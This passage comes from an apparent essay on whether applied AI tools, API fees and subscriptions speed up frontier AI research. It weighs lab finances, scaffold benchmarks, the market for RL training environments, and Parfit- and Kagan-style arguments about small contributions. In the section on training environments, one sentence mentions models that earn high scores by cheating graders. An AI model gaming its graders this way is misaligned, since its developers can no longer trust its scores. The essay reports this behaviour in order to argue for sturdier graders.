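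There is good evidence that the companies can replace a lot of lost revenue with outside finance. In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders then provided for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. It concluded that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much money and access to credit, Anthropic doesn't need a charity's $33,000 to pay for a training run.

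The reply is that a company can sell stock instead of relying on revenue only if investors want to buy it, and investors look at revenue when they decide what to pay. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's debt also supports this side, because Epoch AI says growing revenue makes investors more confident about lending. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts pay for computing power, and computing power produces better AI.

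Stronger sales also lower interest costs, even for a company that could borrow without them, because lenders charge more when they doubt they will be repaid. They wanted 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion of chip financing that depended on Anthropic alone, but only 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom, a chip company, had promised to support. Some of the difference reflects the order in which lenders are repaid, but an extra 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion would cost $660 million a year.

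OpenAI has had a harder time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that investors wanted fewer of its shares after it spent heavily on computing. In October, OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that this was $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, and that the news fed talk of a bubble. Revenue was still running at that rate at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter, so it has to keep attracting investment, and disappointing sales make that harder.

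The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 partially tested the two arguments. If frontier companies depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI in general, this was a very bad time for Anthropic to sell shares. Yet it priced them at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and its initial proceeds were the largest of any first offering. (SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, though later sales to its underwriters brought its total to $85.7 billion.) Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day of trading, although American share indexes had just hit seven-month lows.

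A fall in the market didn't leave Anthropic short of money. That counts against the idea that frontier research would soon lose its funding if investors became a little less excited about AI. Sales may still matter, because Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, which is probably why investors still wanted the shares. Nobody knows what they would have paid in a calmer market. Each extra 1% on the price would have brought in about $800 million, so the fall could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars without stopping any of its plans. A company with weak sales would have been a better test, but no frontier company with shrinking sales tried to go public that autumn.

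A smaller piece of evidence shows more directly how investors react to revenue. According to Mowshowitz, when Anthropic's third-quarter growth was slower than in the spring, its expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, or $40 billion on a valuation of a trillion dollars. Investors clearly respond to sales, though it took a shortfall of billions of dollars to produce this response.

Whether customers' spending funds frontier research also depends on the time frame. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from September 2026. It had $146.6 billion available at the start of that period, including a credit line, and raised $81.3 billion after that. It can therefore pay for the next year or two almost regardless of what its customers spend. Sacra estimates that about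 $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, and Anthropic can't pay that without enormous sales or investors who expect them.

If superintelligence may be a year away, as Christiano thinks, Anthropic has already raised the money that would build it, so cancelling a subscription today would hardly slow it down. Revenue matters more if the danger is five or ten years off. OpenAI is a less clear case because its losses are much larger.

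Money may not be the main limit on frontier research. Axios reported that the largest technology companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and still wouldn't have enough computing power to meet demand. While chips are scarce, part of any extra spending raises their price or diverts them from a competitor, which adds little to the industry's total research. Over several years, higher prices fund new chip factories, and extra spending then buys more computing power.

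The companies that build data centres may also run out of spare cash. Epoch AI's overview of AI finances found that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares, but they are then relying on investors, as OpenAI does. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* argues that if the supply of capital slows, frontier companies will spend less on developing AI. Revenue from ordinary customers would then matter much more than it does now.

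### The boycott of ChatGPT

A boycott tries to reduce research funding through the same routes. Some people boycotted ChatGPT in 2026, but OpenAI's accounts show no obvious loss of revenue. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third. These totals don't rule out an effect, because nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned without the boycott. New models, price cuts and sales of AI agents could easily hide the loss of many subscribers. The stagnation in October and November doesn't show that the boycott worked either, since OpenAI also faced several strong rivals.

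The effect of cancelling subscriptions would probably be hard to see. If a million people cancelled $20 monthly subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about half a percent of $50 billion. The company's president has said that most of its revenue now comes from businesses, which limits the effect individual subscribers can have.

Many boycotters may never have paid. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $4 billion on serving free users in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so each free user cost it roughly $4 or $5 a year. OpenAI has since started showing advertisements, but in August 2026 they were bringing in only about $1 billion a year from more than a billion users. A free user who leaves may therefore save the company money. OpenAI loses a little of the audience it can show investors, and whatever the person's conversations were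 worth as training data.

The effect of a boycott also depends on where the boycotters go. If a million subscribers move from ChatGPT to Claude, frontier companies as a group lose no revenue, and Anthropic may keep a larger share of each dollar than OpenAI did. That could still be an improvement if Anthropic is the safer company. Dickens, who subscribes to Claude, considered this argument but suspected that speeding up Anthropic was bad too.

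Tool makers face the same choice with larger sums. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic and OpenAI are both frontier companies, so to reduce the total that frontier companies receive, Spellbook would have had to buy fewer requests or use a model from outside that group.

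## Whether applied work makes frontier models better

Developers of applied tools who pay a frontier company nothing could still help it build stronger models through the techniques they publish, the data their users produce or the attention their tools attract. These contributions don't appear in financial accounts, so most of the evidence for their size is indirect.

### How a user's trick becomes part of a model

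People who use a model every day find ways to get better results from it, and its developer can then train the next model to work that way unprompted. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known example. At first, users put a few worked solutions in the prompt to make a model write out its reasoning. A developer can train a model to do this without the examples by having it reason in writing about thousands of problems, keeping the attempts that seem correct and training the model on them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind from 2022, in which researchers trained a model on its own written reasoning and its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests rose.

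Conjecture traced the idea to AI Dungeon players, but Christiano wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. He thought it spread slowly partly because it didn't work very well yet.

In the results Davidson and colleagues collected, the technique usually helped large models more than small ones, which fits this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it improved a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. The players may have discovered the technique first, but the companies probably didn't need them to discover it.

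Even a short speed-up would have mattered, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power for initial training. An outsider who brought that change forward by a month would have sped up AI far more than a typical applied tool does.

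### Gains without retraining in 2023

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare different ways of improving a finished model. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test may not be equally hard to gain, so they converted each improvement into computing power. They called the result the "compute-equivalent gain" and calculated it as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount C of computing power.
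2. Measure the score again with the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that test as training with five times the computing power.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
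|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one group of tests, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold that explores several courses of action | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
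| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The scaffold in the table let GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4, although Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computing power to train. This didn't require a frontier company's budget. Extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. They warned that many different people could therefore extend what frontier models can do, which is what a strict critic fears from a free scaffold.

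Davidson and colleagues' figures probably overstate the gains from these techniques. They ran no experiments of their own and took most of the results from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had good reason to choose tests on which it did well. Giving a model a calculator mainly improves its arithmetic, whereas making it bigger usually improves almost everything it does. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models.

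### What a scaffold adds in 2026

Public leaderboards now list many agents, so researchers can compare one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, made such comparisons using 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Most of the models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Bulut therefore also analysed 35 entries in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped.

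In this group, differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability and differences between scaffolds for 14%. The other 5% depended on how well a particular model and scaffold worked together. On a second test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. The first estimate is based on only 35 entries, so the scaffolds' share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

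A 14% share of the variance is a larger effect than it sounds, because variance is a squared measure. On Bulut's scale of ability, the standard deviation is about 2.3 for models and 0.9 for scaffolds. If an average agent solves a problem half the time, replacing its model with one that is a standard deviation better would raise its chance of success to about 91%. Replacing its scaffold with one that is a standard deviation better would raise it to about 72%.

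*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) gives scaffolds more weight. On the same leaderboard, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold for a given model was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points between the best and worst model in a given scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. But a gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of entries, and some teams put more effort into their entries than others. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same scaffold also typically differed by 5.4 points.

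A badly matched scaffold can waste much of a model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software engineering and 34% in a general one. But a new scaffold would need to beat the good one, which seems hard. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, compared the companies' own coding products with its plainer scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an agent completes half the time.

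One of METR's scaffolds has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in this loop as in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of METR's resamples of the results, while OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. The agents get no human help on METR's tasks, though, and both products are mostly for programmers who check in on the agent's work.

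The gap between scaffolds also seems to have narrowed as models improved. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range covers just three scaffolds, but one that reached 76.8% is about 100 lines of code, which a frontier company could write without outside help.

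Scaffolds affect token use more than success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained nine times as much of the variation in success as the choice of scaffold, but Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model stayed within eight percentage points.

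A programmer who releases a scaffold today is therefore more likely to make agents cheaper to run than to make them more capable. Cheaper agents can still speed up AI development, because a frontier company that uses agents for research could run more of them on the same chips. The scaffold may also suit some models much better than others. In Bulut's data, the scaffold that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result gave GPT-4o one of its worst.

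### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Developers also get better models from the same chips by training them more efficiently. Applied teams that publish their tricks could be responsible for a fair share of that progress if most of it comes from thousands of small tricks. If most of it comes from a few big changes, nearly all of these teams contribute almost nothing.

In the influential paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They credited about a fifth of this progress to the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, and the rest to other improvements. They measured these shares on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally.

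Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a total of 21.7 times, but using all the improvements in one model made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

They then compared transformers of several sizes with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. Projecting this to the budgets of 2023 gave three factors. The transformer made training 352 times as efficient, and a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text added a factor of 3.7. All the small improvements together added 2.6:

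352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On the logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for 88% of the total. Over roughly the same period, developers increased the computing power they used about ten-million-fold. When that increase is included, it accounts for about two-thirds of all the progress, the two large changes for 30% and the small improvements for 4%.

The projection accounts for a factor of 3,400 out of the original 22,000, leaving a factor of about 6.5. If small, untested improvements make up the whole remainder, their share rises to about 11%. If a thousand such improvements contributed equally and progress was steady over the eleven years, each would have brought AI forward by four to ten hours.

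Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the projection extends the experiments to about 100,000 times the computing power they used. The projection also ends in 2023 and leaves out scaffolds and reinforcement learning. Work on an applied problem can occasionally produce a large change. The transformer came from work on machine translation, although its inventors were researchers at Google rather than at a small software company.

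A small team might not recognise such a change if it found one, because an improvement that grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment. Discovering its value takes a lot of money. The benefits also go mainly to developers who can afford the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that small developers' methods had improved only about as fast as computer hardware.

Published tricks could also save frontier companies money on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only 10% of that on final training runs for released models. Much of the rest went on experiments. If an outside team's result let OpenAI skip a thousandth of the work outside final training, it would save $4.5 million. But OpenAI would first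 have to believe a result from a small model, and many such results don't hold for large ones.

Better training data may matter more than better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and collections of text from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. They warned that larger models might gain less from carefully selected data, and that many recent advances came from reinforcement learning instead. Most of the better data also consisted of ordinary web pages, selected more carefully without any contribution from users of applied tools.

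### What users' data is worth

A frontier company's agreement with a tool's maker determines whether the company may train on the requests the tool sends. The terms for API customers may differ from those for people who use the company's own chatbot, and either may change. Two tools that look identical to their users can differ on whether training is allowed, so anyone worried about this route would need to read the current contract and check the account's settings.

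If the contract of the charity with the $100,000 API bill allows training, its 830,000 questions a year involve about 40 billion tokens of text the company could use. Nearly all of that text is scientific papers, which the company could get elsewhere. The new material is the questions and any signs of whether the answers were good, such as a doctor correcting a mistake. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. That is about 16 times the charity's yearly total, and MiniMax was learning from a stronger model, whereas a frontier company that trains on its own model's answers learns little unless somebody corrects them.

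Corrections could be valuable, because a frontier company can turn them into tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. If doctors corrected one answer in a hundred and one correction in a hundred was good enough to use, the charity would supply 83 tasks a year, worth $17,000 to $166,000. Both rates are invented, and turning a correction into a task takes work. But the estimate is similar to the $13,000 to $66,000 that the company gains from the charity's fees, so a tool maker who worries about paying those fees should also worry about supplying corrections.

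The charity can avoid this contribution by refusing to let the company train on its requests. The hospital's summary tool sends the developer no data.

### The market for training tasks

Some companies sell useful data directly instead of waiting for users to supply it. One such product is a reinforcement learning environment, a place where a model can practise, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest room for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result. If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, it has no better and worse attempts to compare and learns nothing, so sellers need tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

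SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

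Established data suppliers have also moved toward reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reported that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several large AI developers, now involves this method.

If the firm that writes accounting problems sells 2,000 of them at $1,000 each, it earns $2 million, or 0.2% of the amount Anthropic discussed. That is a much larger share of an input to frontier training than a hospital or charity could supply. The frontier company would spend even more on training with the problems than on buying them. Mechanize, another seller of environments, estimates that training a model on one task takes about $2,400 of computing power, which comes to $4.8 million for all 2,000.

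How much this speeds up AI depends on whether training a model on accounting tasks improves it at anything else. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) treated the trade in training tasks as a sign that models were still far from learning as people do. Companies were paying to teach them one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. If Patel is right, the accounting tasks mostly make models better at accounting. But buyers look for tasks that share skills with other tasks, because they want the training to carry over. So the more the firm's product improves general capabilities, the more it is worth to a frontier company.

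People also disagree about how much the supply of tasks limits progress. In his introduction to the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel said he thought data from human experts lay behind most current AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow very rapid progress but not stop it. On either view, supplying scarce expert data makes AI arrive sooner. Greenblatt, a safety researcher, reported another common argument, that companies have so far trained on very poor environments, so they could speed up a great deal once they get good ones.

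Better environments can make models more honest as well as more capable. The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about graders that a model can't trick, because a model that earns a high score by cheating learns to cheat. A firm that puts more work into its graders therefore reduces one kind of misbehaviour. It also sells a more effective product, because the model spends more of its training learning accounting instead of cheating.

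Ordinary software companies can enter this market without intending to. Barber and Denain think some companies that have partnered with frontier developers, such as Benchling, which makes software for biologists, probably also help create environments or tasks. The literature search service could do the same by letting a frontier company train its models to use a copy of its website. It could also refuse, as Amazon has done by blocking most AI agents from its shop.

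### Application companies that train models and write tests

Some companies that began by building on other people's models now train their own. Cursor is one, and Barber and Denain say it can use its customers' data to build training tasks. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, released a model called SWE-1.6 in April 2026 and says it wants models that are reliable in real work as well as impressive on tests. Such a company may pay frontier developers less than before, but as a developer itself it needs researchers, computing power and new training methods, which frontier companies also want.

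An engineer who joins a company to improve a menu could therefore be helping to train models two years later. The product may still look the same to customers, so the engineer would have to watch what work the company is doing. The crop-disease team also trains its own model, but a model that recognises leaves doesn't lead naturally to one that writes software or does research.

Application companies also write tests that frontier companies use to measure their progress. For the first version of its FrontierCode test in June 2026, Cognition asked more than 20 experienced open-source developers to write tasks based on the software they maintain. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that the developers spent over 40 hours on each task and decided what a code change must do for them to accept it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main set in the next version has 100 tasks.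 At 40 hours each, those would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 a month later, it reported a score of 49.1% on the test, the highest in its comparison. A result like this is useful to Anthropic's customers, and it also helps the company's researchers decide what to work on next. They can look at the half of the test that the model failed, build or buy similar tasks, and train the next model on those. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that it received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for testing, although the same environment can be used for both.

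A public test may also end up in the training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some of the test's problems. This mostly raised the models' scores rather than their programming ability. Cognition's test probably helps frontier companies more by showing them what good code looks like than by giving their models 100 problems to memorise. Nobody has measured how much faster the test makes those models improve.

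### ChatGPT, investors and new entrants

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a product that sped up the whole field by attracting money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits it with starting the AI boom. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, grew its sales of those chips and related products more than fourfold in 2023, after which growth slowed to about 70% a year.

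The size of the jump gives a rough idea of ChatGPT's effect. If Nvidia's sales had grown by 70% in 2023 instead of quadrupling, they would have been less than half as large, and would have taken about another 19 months at that pace to reach the same level. ChatGPT doesn't account for all 19 months, because other companies were building chatbots too, and one of them might have set off the same boom a little later. The additional chips also don't all go to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power still had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

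The case nevertheless supports the strict critics on an important point. Outside developers could have built something like ChatGPT months before OpenAI did. If a small company had done so in the spring of 2022, an applied tool with no new technique might have started the boom half a year earlier. Very few products could have such an effect. The one that did was among the fastest-growing in history, and investors would have learned much less from a second chatbot than from the first.

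It is harder to say how many people a product draws into frontier work. Davidson and colleagues note that AutoGPT, a free scaffold for building agents, was the most popular new project on GitHub in April 2023 and that many similar scaffolds followed. Christiano observed at the time that such tools had caught on before they worked well. A scaffold can therefore attract programmers to agents even if it adds nothing to what agents can do. But some of those programmers would have become interested anyway, and many never worked for a frontier company. The sellers of training environments are also new entrants, but frontier companies' own spending attracted them.

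### The routes that apply to each tool

The table gives a rough judgement of how each of the five tools might help frontier companies.

| Tool | Techniques | Users' data | Training tasks and tests | Attention and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease classifier | Almost nothing | None | None | Almost nothing |
| Hospital summary tool | Almost nothing | None | None | Slight |
| Literature search service | Slight | Yes, if the contract allows it | Only if it shares its product or publishes a test | Slight, unless it becomes very popular |
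| Free agent scaffold | Yes, mainly lower costs | Possibly, from its users' requests | Only if developers use it to train or test models | Yes, among programmers |
| Training tasks | Some, in the design of graders | Not needed | Yes, directly | Slight |

The classifier's photographs could help a general model if the team published them, but a frontier company has little use for a few thousand pictures of cassava leaves. If the hospital tool ran on a frontier model's API, the company might be able to train on what the doctors wrote.

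The scaffold's programmer has the least control over how others use the work. After publishing the code, the programmer can't control who copies it, and each user decides separately whether a frontier company may train on the agent's work. The search service can resolve most of the concern in its case by paying for one contract that forbids training on its requests.

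## Whether a very small contribution to a large risk counts

Most applied tools, and nearly all individual customers, add very little to frontier research. Builders and customers who accept this still have to decide whether such a small addition gives them a moral reason to stop building or buying these tools.

### The dispute over a $20 subscription

Effective altruists have mostly debated this question as customers deciding whether to pay for AI products. *Cancelling GPT subscription* (adekcz, 2024) urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to stop paying for ChatGPT because many safety-minded staff had left OpenAI. It granted that $20 a month has only a tiny chance of leading to unsafe AGI, but argued that because the harm could include human extinction, paying OpenAI might be "by far the most horrific act" many people regularly commit.

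In an earlier discussion of the same subscription, a commenter argued that tracking minor harms like this causes more stress than it is worth. The subscriber worked on AI safety, and the commenter thought this work affected the risk far more than the subscription did. A higher estimate of the danger would not change the comparison, because it would raise the value of the safety work as much as the harm of the subscription.

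That reply works for safety researchers but not for most users of applied tools. A farmer's cassava is worth the same whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%, so a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case against a tool without making the tool more useful.

A rough calculation shows how large the harm might be. At its 2025 gross margin of 33%, OpenAI keeps $79 of a $240 yearly subscription, about five billionths of the $15 billion it spent on research that year. Suppose a year of OpenAI's research brings AGI two months closer, and each year closer causes about eight million expected deaths, as in the earlier invented example. A year's subscription then brings AGI closer by about three hundredths of a second and causes about 0.007 expected deaths, or one for every 140 subscribers. If OpenAI would replace nine-tenths of the money it loses from a cancelled subscription with money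 from investors, there is one expected death for every 1,400 subscribers.

### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes five mistakes people make when they judge acts whose effects are small or combine with other people's.

One mistake is to give each person an equal share of the total effect. Suppose a hundred trapped miners will survive if four people stand on a platform, and five people go. By equal shares, each saves 20 lives. But if the fifth person could have saved ten other people alone, ten fewer people survive because that person went to the mine. Parfit concluded that people should ask what difference their own act makes. A tool maker who divides the industry's harm by the number of tools makes the same mistake. If a hundred similar search services compete, closing one changes little,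 because its customers will use another. The first product to convince investors, however, may add far more to the harm than an equal share.

Another mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit considered a voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit to each American from the better candidate's victory. Voting may therefore be worth the trouble, even though the vote will almost certainly not change the result.

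Parfit accepted that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he didn't think it irrational to consider the same chance of killing a million. Small risks also matter when people run them many times. Suppose each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such parts each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

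It is also a mistake to ignore an effect on other people because it is trivial or because nobody could notice it. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one button makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit thought each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone. By the same reasoning, a tool maker can't dismiss speeding up AI by half a minute merely because nobody would notice it.

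### The threshold argument

Even if one purchase probably makes no difference, it may have a small chance of making a large one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, illustrated this with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. It is still one chicken if the butcher orders in batches of 50 or 100, because the chance of causing an order falls in proportion as the batch grows.

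Whether a customer made a difference depends on the day's total. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, no customer made a difference, not even the one who bought the fiftieth, because the butcher would still have sold at least 50 without that sale. If he sells exactly 75, every customer made a difference, because without any one of the sales he would have sold only 74.

Research spending can work in the same way. Suppose a frontier company builds whole data centres at a time, so it spends another $4 billion on research each time its gross profit grows by $4 billion. The charity with the $100,000 API bill adds $33,000 to that profit. If nobody knows how close the company is to its next step, the chance that the charity triggers it is:

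$33,000 ÷ $4,000,000,000 = 0.00000825

That is about 1 in 121,000. Multiplying it by $4 billion gives an expected effect of $33,000, the same as if the company had put the charity's money directly into research.

Safety may have a threshold too, if the research has to be finished before AGI arrives. Bringing AGI half a minute closer then makes no difference if researchers would have finished a month early or a year late. It matters only if they would have finished with less than half a minute to spare, which is very unlikely, but in that case it would make them too late.

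### How buffers change the result

The threshold argument assumes that the buyer doesn't know how far away the threshold is. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) gives an example in which the buyer does know. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Sales and production may rise together on average over a large enough range, but one more sale this month has almost no chance of being the 18,001st. It just reduces Richard's buffer of unsold shirts by one.

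Kagan allowed an exception for buyers with special information. Budolfson argued that this kind of information is common because real supply chains have slack throughout, as when meat expires in a warehouse. He concluded that the expected effect of one purchase is often much closer to zero than to the average effect.

To add a buffer to the research example, suppose the company expects a gross profit of $10 billion. It raises its research budget by $4 billion if profit exceeds $12 billion, cuts it by $4 billion if profit falls below $8 billion, and makes further changes at intervals of $4 billion. The charity's $33,000 now affects the research budget only if it moves profit past one of those thresholds. The chance of that depends on how accurately people can predict profit. The table assumes that possible profits follow a bell curve.

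| Range that has a 95% chance of containing the profit | Chance that the charity changes the budget | Expected effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| $9 billion to $11 billion | 1 in 57 million | $71 |
| $8 billion to $12 billion | 1 in 281,000 | $14,000 |
| $6 billion to $14 billion | 1 in 123,000 | $32,500 |

The buffer removes almost all of the expected harm if profit is easy to predict, but almost none if profit is hard to predict, because the company might then be close to a line without the charity knowing.

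Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, made the same reply to Budolfson about meat. They cited an estimate that buying a million more chickens leads farms to raise about 760,000 more. They assumed that a shopper can predict yearly American consumption to within about 20 million chickens, and calculated that one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken on average. They also answered the worry that a shopper's signal gets lost on its way to the farm. They argued that if only a tenth of signals got through, a million purchases would also lose nine-tenths of their effect, but large changes in demand clearly do change production.

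McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, added that a shop's surplus stock alone doesn't tell buyers whether they are near the threshold at which the shop changes its order. A shop that always orders a thousand chickens too many still orders more when sales rise.

Frontier companies' profits seem hard to predict. OpenAI's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 was running nearly 20% below its own projections, and an error of that size in a $10 billion profit forecast would be about $2 billion. Outsiders know even less than the companies do, so a charity can't use this kind of buffer as an excuse.

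A large cash reserve is a better reason to discount a small contribution. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before it went public, and an extra fee mainly makes that money last slightly longer. In the case of chickens, a delay before the effect hardly matters, because a farm that raises fewer birds next year still spares them. But research money spent after AGI arrives can't have made it arrive sooner, so if AGI comes before the reserve runs out, the fee may have had no effect on when it came.

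This excuse covers groups as well as individuals. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that the best reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to everyone who might join in. Its example is a buffer so large that all the willing people together couldn't breach it. A million people cancelling ChatGPT would cost OpenAI about $80 million a year in gross profit at the 2025 margin. If that is too little to affect its research, the boycott won't slow AI, and its members have no duty to continue it for that purpose.

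### Counting the benefits

Even without a buffer, the threshold argument shows only that the expected harm of a purchase equals the average harm per purchase. Kagan could condemn buying a chicken because he assumed that the bird's suffering outweighs the buyer's enjoyment of the meal. Critics of applied tools can't simply assume that the average harm from contributing to such a tool outweighs the benefit.

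On the assumptions used for the subscription, the charity's $33,000 causes about three expected deaths a year. The charity answers 830,000 questions from doctors, so it prevents more deaths than it causes if more than one answer in 280,000 prevents one.

For the free agent scaffold, the average effect matters more than the typical one. Most scaffolds attract few users, but a very small number may lead thousands of programmers to start building agents. A programmer who can't tell in advance whether this scaffold will do so should take that chance into account, even if it is only one in a thousand.

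Expected value can't settle some threshold cases that involve infinities, as Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. Suppose someone thinks extinction would be infinitely bad. Any chance of hastening it then outweighs every saved harvest, but so does any chance of preventing it, and most useful tools have some chance of each. That person can't use expected value to decide which chance matters more unless they put a limit on how bad extinction would be.

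### Taking part in wrongdoing

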